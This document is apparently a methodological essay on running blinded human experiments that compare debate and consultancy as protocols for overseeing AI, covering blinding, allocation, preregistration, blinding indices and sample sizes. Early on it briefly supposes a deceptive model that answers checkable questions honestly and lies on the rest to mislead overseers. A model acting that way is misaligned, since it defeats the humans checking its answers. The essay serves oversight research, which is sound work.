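Without identity blinding, a consultancy score from 2023 partly reflects what people thought of GPT-4 that year, and will go out of date as opinions change. Reputation also affects protocols unequally. It favors neither answer in a debate between two copies of the same model, but in consultancy it supports the only answer the judge hears defended.

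Real overseers, however, will usually know which system they are supervising, and a protocol that works only when they don't know would be of little use. Recchia and colleagues add that overseers may guess what a model would say, even if it is not taking part, and favor that answer before the session starts. They call this an implicit consultancy effect and suggest that some experiments deliberately create it by first showing judges the model's ordinary answer.

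But an experiment can be realistic without giving judges a track record they can trust. People can measure a model's accuracy only on questions whose answers they can check. A deceptive model might answer those reliably and lie on the others, and its record would then mislead the overseer on the questions where oversight matters most. An experiment could reproduce this by showing judges the model's true record on easy questions, then testing the judges on hard questions that the model gets right only half the time.

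Hiding the model's name seems to be the better default for comparing protocols, but revealing it seems to be the better way to test a protocol before anyone relies on it. An experiment can also do both.

### Measuring the protocol and the reputation together

In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more things independently. Here they would assign each judge at random to debate or consultancy, and also to seeing the model's name and record or not seeing them. If D and C stand for accuracy under debate and consultancy, the effect of the name on debate's lead is

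(D_shown − C_shown) − (D_hidden − C_hidden)

A positive result would mean that debate's advantage grows when judges know what they are supervising.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a reputation. Suppose judges are right in 80% of sessions with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones, and showing the consultant's name makes judges ten percentage points more likely to agree with either kind. Their accuracy becomes 90% with honest consultants and 50% with dishonest ones. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy stays at 70%, even though judges now accept more wrong answers. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same change raises accuracy from 75% to 80% and looks like an improvement. This is another reason to report results separately for right and wrong consultants.

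The design needs many judgements. With 200 in each of the four groups and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points for debate's average lead and about 11 points for the change in that lead. Reducing the margin for the change to 5 points would take roughly 1,000 judgements per group, and more if judges or questions repeat.

Researchers could also vary the actual speaker independently of the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants read advice written by people or a language model; 255 were told that an AI had written it and 245 that a person had. The model's advice scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than the human advice under either label, while advice labeled as human scored 0.26 higher than advice labeled as AI. An experiment with only true labels could not have separated these two opposing effects.

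False labels deceive participants, so researchers have to tell them the truth afterwards. An invented name like "DiscoveryAI" doesn't falsely credit a real company, but it can't show how a company's reputation affects judges. Researchers who only want to learn the effect of a real name can avoid deception by showing the true name to some judges and withholding it from the others.

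## Keeping the experimenters' expectations out of the result

Judges who do not know the answer, the honest side or the model's name may still pick up which protocol the researchers hope will win. Researchers can also bias a result without any contact with the judges, for example when they decide which sessions to drop. Studies of Rosenthal's students and Doyen's experimenters showed that expectations can change results, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in an oversight experiment, so readers have to judge the risk in each study from its design and data.

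### Researchers who judge their own experiment

The most obvious risk in the New York experiment of Michael and colleagues is that the six researchers who took part were less patient with consultants than with debaters. All six debated and judged, and two also helped to design the experiment, recruit debaters, run feedback sessions, analyze the results and classify the judges' errors. Another 12 of the 19 participants came from the university's debate team. They probably knew more about judging two speakers than about questioning one, and may have liked debate better.

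There is some evidence that the experimenters' expectations did not have a large effect. When GPT-4 took the experts' place, the same pool of judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, although the researchers presumably hoped debate would do better there too. Khan and colleagues also found a ten-point lead for debate, using judges hired through an annotation platform.

But even a small bias could have changed how convincing the New York result looks. The reported accuracies of 84% and 74% correspond to about 130 correct verdicts in 154 human debates and 71 in 96 human consultancies. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the protocols were equally good, was 0.04. One more correct verdict in consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07 but reduced debate's lead only from 10.5 to 9.4 percentage points.

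A direct test for this bias would compare debate's lead among judges who were authors with its lead among the other judges. In a new experiment, authors can judge the pilot sessions, as they did here to choose length limits, and outsiders can judge the main test.

### Recruiting, instructions and contact

Recchia and colleagues recruited freelancers for their second study partly on staff members' impressions of how committed and cooperative they were. This affects who the results apply to, but it can't favor either group if the freelancers are then randomly assigned. Selecting judges by their accuracy is riskier, because doing so during debate sessions may keep the people who happen to do well with debate. Khan and colleagues avoided this by screening judges for agreement and quality of explanation.

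Instructions are easy to standardize. Recchia and colleagues gave both groups the same text, which explained that some participants would see research suggestions and others would not. Instructions for a comparison of debate and consultancy could call both "formats" and avoid the word "baseline".

Judges who try both protocols will form their own opinions of them. After the fourth of seven pilot experiments, 16 of Khan and colleagues' 21 judges filled in a questionnaire, and 75% of them said debates were easier to judge. Debates may really be easier to judge, but this result means that many judges had a favorite before the main test. It would be safer to ask such questions at the end.

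In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each judged one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy. Participants answered questions about bias only after choosing the culprit, so the questions could not prompt them to look for bias while judging. Seeing only one debate also kept them from comparing conditions.

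Coaching is harder to control. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions, mostly about consultancy and AI experts, because participants already had plenty of practice with human debates. They advised judges to ask for quotes from the beginning and end of the story, and told dishonest consultants that they could deny the story contained contrary evidence. The first tip should raise accuracy in consultancy and the second should lower it, so it is unclear which protocol the coaching favored.

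The team could reduce this problem by scripting its contact with judges. It would write the training and the answers to common questions in advance, spend equal time on each condition, and log every other message. Staff who answer technical questions or decide whether a crashed session counts should see the session number but not the condition. A judge may reveal the condition by writing "my consultant has stopped replying", so someone else has to screen the messages, or software has to handle routine problems.

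### Deciding who gets which condition, and when

In the New York experiment, consultancy started four months after debate, and AI experts joined a month later still. The mix of participants had changed by then. Michael and colleagues partly controlled for this with a statistical model that allowed judges to differ in skill. It put the log-odds of a correct verdict at 1.8 for human debate and 0.7 lower for human consultancy. For a typical judge, that means

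debate: 1/(1 + e^−1.8) ≈ 86%

consultancy: 1/(1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 75%

The gap remained, with a p-value of 0.0487. This makes it less likely that a change of judges explains debate's lead, but the model did not include the date or the debaters. Comparing the consultancies only with debates from the same months would control for the date but leave out many debates.

Random allocation from the start avoids the problem. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several ways to do it. In a parallel design, each person stays in one condition. In a crossover design, each person goes through the conditions in a random order. In an interleaved design, each task is randomly assigned to a condition, sometimes within blocks that keep the number of tasks per condition even.

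Khan and colleagues' judges used all four protocols during the same four weeks, so timing cannot explain debate's lead in their test. Having each judge use every protocol also cancels out differences in skill between judges, but it lets them compare the protocols and carry tactics from one to another. A parallel design, as in the detective experiment, prevents both by giving each judge only one protocol, but it needs more people.

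Whichever design a team chooses, the people who enroll judges and schedule sessions should not be able to predict the next condition. Otherwise a coordinator might save a promising judge for a debate. This is called concealed allocation. A computer generates the whole list in advance, and the software reveals each condition only after the coordinator has committed a judge to the session. Blocks of a fixed size undermine this. If every four sessions contain two debates and two consultancies, anyone who knows the pattern can always predict the fourth, and can predict the third whenever the first two match, which happens a third of the time. On average, that makes

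(1 + 1/3)/4 = 1/3

of the allocations predictable. Varying the block size at random makes prediction much harder.

### Revising the protocol before the test

Khan and colleagues spent five weeks revising their experiment, during which they collected 2,362 human judgements. They changed the debater model, the prompts and the method for choosing persuasive arguments. A team that keeps revising until its favorite protocol wins, and then reports that version, will exaggerate the protocol's advantage.

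That probably did not happen here. Debate beat consultancy in every pilot that included both, so the researchers did not have to search for a version in which it won. In one revision, they made the test harder for their hypothesis by giving consultants twice as many words as each debater, to check whether debate was winning only because its transcripts were longer. The main test used new questions and a combination of settings that had not been used in any pilot. In debates without judge interaction, accuracy in even the best pilot was only four points higher than in the main test.

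Khan and colleagues tuned debaters for win rate instead of judge accuracy, which protects the result from the researchers' hopes as well as from concessions. This does not guarantee a fair comparison between protocols, because a team may still put more work into debaters' prompts than into consultants'. In the main test, however, they gave debaters and consultants the same optimization, with 16 candidate versions of each argument.

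Liu and colleagues used revision differently in the detective experiment, rewriting each manipulated debate until at least one of six language models changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none moved the other way. The manipulations then shifted human verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is good evidence that rhetoric can mislead judges, but not of how often unselected debates do so, because the researchers kept only debates that had already changed a model's verdict.

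### Plans, exclusions and deviations

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and main analysis in a dated registry before collecting data. Recchia and colleagues preregistered both of their studies. Their paper reports all eight predictions from the first study, including the four that failed. One of the failed predictions was that people using a model would beat the model alone.

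In the second study, the registered main test found no significant difference in accuracy between participants with and without research suggestions (p = 0.19). A registered secondary analysis, which used a different measure and more of the data, found that the group with suggestions improved slightly less (p = 0.010). Without a registered plan, the researchers could have presented whichever result they preferred as the main one.

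They also departed from their plans and listed how:

- They corrected an error in a statistical model, and report that the correction made no meaningful difference.
- They dropped several entry requirements for the first study because too few eligible people took part. The plan allowed for this, but some participants may have known more about medicine or law than intended.
- They changed the payments between the two waves of the second study. This matters more, because a bonus for correct answers can change how hard people work.
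- They added an unregistered group that worked without AI, and treat its results as exploratory.

Both groups in the second wave received the same new payments, so the change did not favor either. Recchia and colleagues also reported the waves separately, so readers can compare the results before and after the change. A team that revises a study halfway through should do so before anyone compares the groups' scores.

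Researchers need to take similar care when excluding participants. Liu and colleagues, who also preregistered their study and disclosed deviations, dropped 31 of 400 participants for failing questions about the story or reading too fast. Participants answered those questions after the verdict, so their condition could have affected who failed. For example, someone given a wordier debate might skim more of it. There is no sign that this created the 8.6-point shift, but a team can check by comparing exclusion rates between conditions and repeating the analysis with everyone included. Whoever applies the rules should see neither the condition nor the verdict. This also prevents researchers from doing what Bowman and colleagues did, which was to drop people based on their scores.

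A simpler form of registration needs only ordinary programming tools. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes committing the hypotheses, tests and selection rules to a version-control system, which records every change. Before the evaluation began, the researchers also recorded a hash of the sample and settings, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files it was computed from. They call this self-registration because no outside registry holds the plan. Sending the hash to someone outside the team would give readers independent evidence of the date.

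### Coding errors with the answers masked

Although computers score the verdicts, people decide why judges went wrong, and in both of the main debate experiments those people were authors who knew the right answers. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrongly judged sessions. They attributed 67% of the errors in debates at least partly to the debater with the right answer using evidence poorly, and 74% of those in consultancies to the judge failing to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues reported the same leading causes, at 46% for debates and 52% for consultancies.

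Michael and colleagues use these figures to argue that as experts become more skilled, debate will improve and consultancy will get worse. But the percentages correspond to only about 11 of 24 debates and 13 of 25 consultancies. Coders who knew that the judge had been wrong may also have looked harder for mistakes by the honest debater. The two teams' agreement is reassuring, but they shared an author and may have had the same expectations. The accuracy figures are unaffected because they do not depend on the coding.

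Masked coding could work as follows:

1. Software mixes the wrongly judged sessions with an equal number of correctly judged ones, and removes the answer key, the judges' probabilities and the final verdicts.
2. Two coders record what they can see in each transcript, such as an unanswered objection or a request for evidence that the expert ignored.
3. The coders lock these entries. They then receive the story and the key, and decide whether each expert missed a better quote.
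4. A third person settles disagreements, and the team publishes the codes from both stages.

The coders will still see whether there are one or two experts, so it helps if they don't know which protocol the team favors. It is just as important that they also code sessions that were judged correctly. If honest debaters missed important quotes in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, but also in 40% of the debates that judges got right, the missed quotes would explain very little about the judges' mistakes.

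A small team can do the blinded judging itself. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 183 blinded judgements that its researchers made without hiring anyone. Language models can also act as blinded judges. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), two separate model sessions rated the outcomes without being told which version of the training had produced them. They rated 5.0% of the answers from a placebo version as correct, while the automatic judge used in training had accepted 56.2%. The two methods differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to blinding, but it shows that people should check a sample of any model's ratings.

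### Freezing the analysis on shuffled labels

The person who analyzes the verdicts can work without knowing which protocol is ahead. A computer makes a copy of the data and shuffles the labels "debate" and "consultancy" among each judge's sessions, so that any difference between the protocols in the copy is due to chance. The analyst uses this copy to write the code, test the exclusion rules and draw the graphs. The team then freezes the code and runs it on the true labels.

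The copy must not contain other clues to the condition, such as the number of speakers. If the analysis needs to know whether a consultant argued for the right answer, that entry must be shuffled together with the label. Repeating the shuffle many times also reveals programming errors, because the average gap should be close to zero.

The same shuffles provide a significance test. If the computer shuffles the labels K times, and m of those shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, then

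p = (1 + m)/(K + 1)

If 29 of 999 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, p is 0.03. The test is valid only if the shuffling follows the same procedure as the original random allocation. The test would not have solved the timing problem in New York.

### What a small team can afford

The costs below are rough estimates for an experiment with about 250 sessions. The coding estimate assumes 49 wrong verdicts, as in the New York experiment, 49 correct ones for comparison, and two coders who spend 15 minutes on each transcript.

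| Safeguard | Approximate cost | Affordable for a small team? |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration or a sealed plan | Two or three days of writing | Yes |
| Concealed random allocation | One day of programming | Yes |
| Scripted contact | One or two days of writing, and less freedom to help judges | Yes |
| Analysis on shuffled labels | One or two days | Yes |
| Masked error coding | About 49 hours | Yes, or on a sample |
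| Outside judges | About $4,400 at the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid | Usually |
| Staff who do not know the condition | Another person's time throughout data collection | Often not, but software can replace much of the contact |

Short sessions cost much less. Liu and colleagues paid at most $5 for each 15-minute session, or $2,000 for 400 people before platform fees.

A team that can't take all of these precautions should start with random allocation and outside judges, because nobody can add either after the data are collected. Masked coding can wait, since anyone with the saved transcripts can code them again later.

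## Checking that the blinding held: a worked design

Blinding can fail without anyone noticing, so some clinical trials test it by asking blinded people to guess which treatment each patient received. The possible answers are usually the treatment, the control and "don't know". If right guesses greatly outnumber wrong ones, the people guessing have probably received some information about who got which treatment.

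*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) used this test to find out whether cardiologists could recognize an AI system's work. The researchers gave ten cardiologists 3,495 heart ultrasound scans, each with an initial measurement of how well the heart was pumping. Either the AI or a human sonographer, chosen at random, had made each measurement. The AI could have marked every heartbeat, but the researchers had it mark only one so that its work would look like a sonographer's. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 1,130 scans and wrongly for 845, and were unsure about 1,520.

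### Two indices and a simpler rival

Bang's index, published in 2004, is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by everyone in that arm (a group that receives one of the treatments). If 50 people guess right, 20 guess wrong and 30 don't know,

Bang = (50 − 20)/100 = 0.30

with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.45. The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers often count anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, but Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, describe such cut-offs as ad hoc. In the heart-scan trial, the index was 0.07 for the AI's scans and 0.09 for the sonographers'.

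James's index, from 1996, gives one number for the whole trial:

James = [1 + d + (1 − d)K]/2

Here d is the proportion who answer "don't know". K is the share of guesses that were wrong, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the share expected by chance. Suppose a second arm of 100 people answers just like the first. Then 40 of the 140 guesses are wrong, or 28.6%, against 50% expected by chance, so K is −0.43 and

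James = [1 + 0.30 + 0.70 × (−0.43)]/2 ≈ 0.50

The index is 0 if everyone guesses right and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". When the arms are equal in size and both guesses are equally popular, it equals the proportion of people who did not guess right, which here is 20% plus 30%, or 50%.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) argue in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* that both indices can mislead. They propose using the proportion of the treatment arm who guess "treatment" minus the proportion of the control arm who guess the same.

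| Answers | James | Bang, each arm | Petroff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses, and half of each arm is right | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Half of each arm is right, the other half doesn't know | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| An acupuncture trial in which most people in both arms guessed "real acupuncture" | 0.52 | 0.50 and −0.60 | −0.05 |

James's index can't distinguish people who are guessing at random from a group in which half know the answer. In the acupuncture trial, Bang's index suggests that blinding failed in both arms, but participants evidently couldn't tell real acupuncture from sham, since 75% of those who had the real treatment and 80% of those who had the sham guessed "real".

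Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option, because how often patients choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In their heart-rhythm trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* describes a surgical trial that made undecided patients guess. Bang's index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one arm and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other, though with 13 patients per arm, a few answers were enough to cause these changes. Some people may leave the question blank if they have to guess. Asking for a guess and a confidence from 50% to 100% seems a good compromise, since people with no idea can say 50%.

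### When a correct guess is not a leak

The main objection to these tests is that people may guess correctly because the treatment works. A patient who recovers quickly will suspect that the pill was real, and the statistician Stephen Senn has argued that a successful blinded trial should produce this kind of unblinding.

Patients' guesses about which treatment they received can also depend on their progress, even when the treatment does nothing. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, surveyed women in two trials of a minor procedure on the lining of the womb meant to help them conceive. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Among women who guessed at the end of the trial, 14 of the 17 who had become pregnant thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who had not become pregnant.

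The epidemiologist David Sackett thought such tests were not worth running. His example was a stroke trial whose doctors expected sulfinpyrazone to work better than aspirin. They guessed that patients who did well were taking sulfinpyrazone, but aspirin was more effective. The CONSORT reporting guideline asked for the results of blinding tests in 2001 but later dropped the request. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still leaves it out, though it encourages researchers who do run a test to report it in full.

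In *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) argue that CONSORT was too quick to give up on testing blinding. They cite a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help against colds, but the vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet. The benefit disappeared among participants who had not worked out what they were taking. This suggests that failed blinding produced the apparent benefit, but it doesn't prove it. People who recovered quickly may have been more likely to guess "vitamin C", and excluding them would hide a real benefit too.

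The heart-scan trial has the same difficulty. Cardiologists changed the AI's measurements less than the sonographers'. The difference was 0.36 points when they guessed the source correctly and 0.44 when they guessed wrongly, so recognizing the AI does not seem to explain its advantage. When they were unsure, the difference was 1.72 points. But the guesses were not assigned at random, so the scans that left cardiologists unsure may have been easier to read.

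Webster and colleagues suggest asking people why they guessed as they did. In the womb-procedure trials, of the women who correctly guessed that they had had the real procedure and gave a reason, 64% mentioned pain. The sham hurt less, so pain helped reveal which procedure they had received. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, by contrast, 20 of the 26 placebo patients who guessed correctly cited a lack of improvement, either alone or along with few side effects. Their answers don't show that the blinding was faulty.

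### Why these indices cannot test side blinding

In a debate experiment, the judge has to work out which debater has the right answer, so asking judges afterwards which debater was honest would only repeat the main question. If 84% of verdicts are right and 16% wrong, Bang's index is 0.68, which in a drug trial would suggest that blinding had failed badly. A protocol that always led judges to the right answer would score 1. Side blinding needs its own checks, such as the content-free test and a search of the transcripts for concessions.

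Guesses are more useful for checking identity and hypothesis blinding, because judges can reach the right verdict without knowing which model is speaking or which protocol the researchers favor. Success may still influence these guesses. For example, a judge who found debate easy may assume that the researchers expected it to win. Asking judges to explain their guesses helps here too.

The two kinds of guess need different indices. Suppose 80% of judges in both arms believe that the researchers expect debate to win. Petroff and colleagues would calculate a difference of zero and call the blinding successful. That is reasonable in a drug trial, where equal hopes in both arms largely cancel out. But judges with this belief might try harder in debate and give up sooner in consultancy. Bang's index would reveal the problem, since it would be 0.60 in each arm if the other 20% guessed wrong.

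A shared guess about which model the judges read is less informative. If most judges name the most famous model, they will seem to recognize it whenever the experiment uses it. A better test uses two models and compares how often judges name the first after reading its output with how often they name it after reading the second model's output.

### Building the experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether debate makes judges more accurate than consultancy.

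The team collects 90 short stories, ideally unpublished, and writes one hard question about each, with two possible answers. Two people read each story and answer its question without seeing the official answer. Debaters in the New York experiment called the official answer arguable or wrong about 13% of the time, so 90 questions should leave the 76 that the experiment needs.

**Transcripts.** Two language models each handle 38 of the stories, chosen at random. For every story, two copies of the same model hold a debate, and a single copy prepares two consultancies, one for each answer. Debates and consultancies have the same total word limit. A questioner who doesn't know the answer puts one question to each side after every round. Software checks quotes, removes names and converts everything to plain text.

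Preparing transcripts in advance prevents telltale delays and lets the team look for leaks before anyone judges. It also allows judges with different information to read identical arguments. But judges can't ask their own questions, which may hurt consultancy more than debate because nobody else challenges the consultant. The result will apply to reading transcripts, so the team would need a live experiment to learn how well judges question an expert.

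**Judges and allocation.** The team recruits judges from outside and screens them for relevant knowledge. A computer assigns each judge to one protocol and one model. It uses randomly varying block sizes and keeps each assignment hidden until the judge has enrolled. Each judge reads ten transcripts, each about a different story. For every consultancy, the computer chooses at random whether the consultant argues for the correct answer. A separate group answers the same questions without transcripts to provide the naive baseline.

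| Role | What they see | What the team hides |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who check the answers | Story, question, both answers | Official answer, until they have chosen |
| Model experts | Story, question, both answers, assigned answer | Official answer |
| Questioner | Question, both answers, arguments so far | Story, official answer, expected winner |
| Judges | Question, both answers, one transcript | Story, official answer, model's name, expected winner |
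| Coordinator | Judge's code and session number | Protocol, model, next allocation |
| Analyst | Verdicts with shuffled protocol labels | True labels, until the code is final |

**Judging.** Each judge goes through the same steps:

1. The judge reads standard instructions and practices on easy questions, with feedback.
2. For each of the ten stories, the judge reads the question and answers and records a prior credence.
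3. The judge reads the transcript, picks an answer and gives a final probability. There is no feedback.
4. After the tenth verdict, the judge says which of the two models wrote the arguments and whether the researchers expected debate or consultancy to do better, with a confidence and a reason for each guess. The judge also reports any story that seemed familiar.

The guesses come last because asking earlier might make judges look for clues. Waiting may make little difference to the answers. Lensen and colleagues asked 113 women both early and late, and 75% gave the same answer both times.

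**Discards.** The team publishes its rules before collecting any verdicts:

- It drops a question if either reader disagrees with the official answer.
- It replaces a transcript if an expert concedes, names itself or mentions its instructions. Someone who doesn't know the official answer makes this decision before any judge sees the transcript.
- It drops a judgement if the judge recognized the story or gave either answer a prior credence of 90% or more. This applies whether or not the judge was right, because dropping only the correct early favorites would lower accuracy artificially.
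- It never drops judges for their accuracy or for guessing the model or hypothesis.

The main analysis compares the proportion of correct verdicts under debate and consultancy, giving equal weight to consultants arguing for right answers and those arguing for wrong ones. Because the computer assigned each judge to a single protocol, a significance test based on shuffled labels must shuffle them between judges, not between individual sessions.

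### How many judges

The team can base its calculation on the 84% and 74% accuracies that Michael and colleagues reported for human debate and consultancy. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each protocol needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26]/(0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256

independent judgements. In the first bracket, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. That it equals debate's accuracy is a coincidence.

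Ten verdicts from one judge are not independent, because some judges are better than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike two verdicts from the same judge are than verdicts from different judges. If it is 0.05, the team must multiply its sample by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

which gives about 371 judgements, or 38 judges per protocol. Those 38 judges make 380 judgements, five for each of the 76 questions. Enrolling 43 would allow for one in ten dropping out.

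The value of 0.05 is plausible for human experts. Michael and colleagues estimated how much judges varied in skill, and their figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.02 for human debate and 0.08 for human consultancy. For GPT-4 as consultant, the figure is about 0.3. Although that estimate comes from only 76 sessions, the experiment described here also uses models as experts, so the team should check how many judges it would need if the correlation were higher.

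| Intraclass correlation | Ten judgements per judge | Five judgements per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 371 judgements, 38 judges | 307 judgements, 62 judges |
| 0.10 | 486 judgements, 49 judges | 358 judgements, 72 judges |
| 0.30 | 947 judgements, 95 judges | 563 judgements, 113 judges |

These numbers are per protocol. If judges vary a lot, it is more efficient to recruit more of them and give each one less to do.

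The assumed accuracies matter as much. Rahman and colleagues found accuracies of 70.1% for debate and 60.0% for consultancy. The gap is almost the same, but detecting it takes about 346 independent judgements per protocol, because verdicts vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%. If debate's true lead is only five points, the team needs about 1,040 per protocol. A lead that small is a real possibility, because the ten-point lead in New York was only just statistically significant, and effects that barely reach significance tend to be overestimates.

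*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows how relying on a conventional effect size can produce too small a sample. Its sample-size calculation assumed a "medium" effect, which wasn't based on earlier debate results, and put the number needed at 20 people in each of ten groups. Reliably detecting the nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy would take about 495 judges per protocol, more than five times as many as the study had. The study had only about a one in five chance of finding that difference significant.

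### An arm with weaker blinding

A third arm can measure whether hypothesis blinding affects the result. Another 38 judges read the same debates as the masked debate judges, but the team adds one sentence to their instructions, truthfully telling them that the researchers expect debate to work better than consultancy. If the two groups' accuracy differs by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from that sentence. The team could test identity blinding the same way by adding the model's name instead.

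The informed arm also tests whether the guessing question works. Nearly all the informed judges should say that the researchers expected debate to win. If they don't, they either didn't read the instructions or misunderstood the question, and a good blinding index among the masked judges would be only weak evidence that the blinding held.

Suppose Bang's index is 0.90 among informed judges and 0.30 among masked ones, and the informed judges are 4 percentage points more accurate. If accuracy rises in proportion to the index, then whatever the masked judges worked out for themselves added about

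4 × 0.30/(0.90 − 0.30) = 2 points

to their score. This is a rough estimate, but it says more about the likely bias than an index alone.

With 38 judges in each of the two debate arms, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points. This comparison could reveal a very large effect, but finding no difference would not rule out a bias of 5 points, half of debate's ten-point lead. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 170 judges in each arm. Even then, the comparison would cover only debate. To learn how the sentence changes debate's lead, the team would also have to add it for some consultancy judges.

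The check on identity blinding is also imprecise. The two masked arms have 76 judges, 38 for each model. If 22 of the 38 judges who read the first model's output name that model, and 16 of the 38 who read the second model's output also name the first, the difference is 0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.22. That result would rule out widespread recognition of the models but not a modest amount.

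### What to report

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a sample of 300 blinded trials in which only 8% reported on the risk of unblinding. *TIDieR-Placebo*, a checklist for describing placebos, asks whether researchers measured blinding, how they did it and what they found. A report on an oversight experiment should include:

- what each role knew, how the team hid the rest, and any known breach
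- where the questions came from, how many the team dropped, and the naive baseline on the questions it kept
- how the computer assigned judges, and who could see the allocations
- the distribution of prior credences in each arm
- the assumptions behind the sample size, including the intraclass correlation
- the results of tests for side leaks, and the number of transcripts replaced
- the exact wording and timing of the guessing questions, with counts of every answer, the reasons judges gave, and each index with its interval
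- the number of judgements discarded in each arm, and the main result with those judgements put back
- accuracy in each arm with its interval, split by whether the consultant was right or wrong

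## Which debate results hold when judges are blinded

Six experiments published between 2022 and 2026 tested whether debate helps people find right answers, and none of them used every safeguard in the worked design. Judges gained nothing from debate in the first two, where they could look at the story the questions were about. They did better with debate in the next two, where researchers hid the story, and in the last two, which used facts about the real world that judges might already have known or had opinions about.

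### Judges who could read the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers a question about a *QuALITY* story, two possible answers and 90 seconds to search the text. The workers rotated through three conditions and never saw the same question twice. In the first condition, they had only the story. In the second, they also had short quotes that hired writers had picked to support each answer, each linked to its place in the text. The third added a written argument for each answer.

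Workers were more accurate when they were given quotes, but adding arguments did not help further. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers often chose and that careful readers judged the best distractor. On these questions, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes added, and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who said they had read them.

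The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody rebutted the misleading ones. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added rebuttals and gave 16 judges up to five minutes for each decision. All the judges had the story and the quotes. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. They abstained in 7% or 8% of cases. When these cases are excluded, accuracy was roughly 81% without arguments and 78% with them, and the difference is not statistically significant.

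Leaks cannot explain why debate failed here, because a leak would have raised debate's score. Parrish and colleagues found little sign of a leak. Workers slightly preferred longer arguments, but arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. The researchers also looked for words typical of either side and found no clear pattern.

Other features of the design may have made debate look worse than it is. In the first experiment, writers earned 50 cents when a judge chose their wrong answer but only 10 cents when a judge chose their right one. The judges in the second experiment were the half of a larger pool who answered most accurately after seeing the story, so they were good at finding answers by themselves. Most importantly, a judge who has the story can check each answer against it and may not need the arguments. The two experiments suggest that short arguments add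 little for people who can consult the source, but they might still help people who can't.

### Judges who never saw the story

In Michael and colleagues' New York experiment, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers estimate that even a perfect judge could have reached only about 92.5%, because some official answers were arguable or wrong.

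Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping immediately at 50/50, which scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 with two GPT-4 debaters and −1.16 with a GPT-4 consultant. They picked the right answer at least 74% of the time in every condition, but extra rounds and confident mistakes lowered their scores. A judge who puts 95% on the wrong answer scores below −4.

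With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. This null result is weak evidence, partly because 87 debates and 76 consultancies leave a margin of error of about 12 points on the difference. Debate could be anywhere from 15 points less accurate than consultancy to 10 points more accurate. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It supplied about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did, and judges rated its engagement with its opponent 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people.

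Hypothesis blinding was the weak point of the New York study. Khan and colleagues used outside judges and ran every protocol during the same weeks, and judges were still more accurate with debate (88%) than with consultancy (78%).

Each protocol had two versions. In the interactive version, judges questioned the experts themselves. In the static version, judges only read a finished transcript, in which a language model had questioned the consultant. Debate outperformed consultancy in both the interactive version (p = 0.048) and the static version (p = 0.001). The static comparison is better evidence for blinding, because judges who ask no questions cannot question consultants less patiently than debaters. Judges were equally accurate in interactive and static debate, so being able to ask questions did not help them.

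The main remaining weakness is that all 953 judgements concern the same 47 questions. Using the same questions for every protocol makes the comparison fair, but debate's lead might have been different with another 47. Khan and colleagues repeated the test with language models as judges on 400 questions, and debate beat consultancy with every non-expert model they tried.

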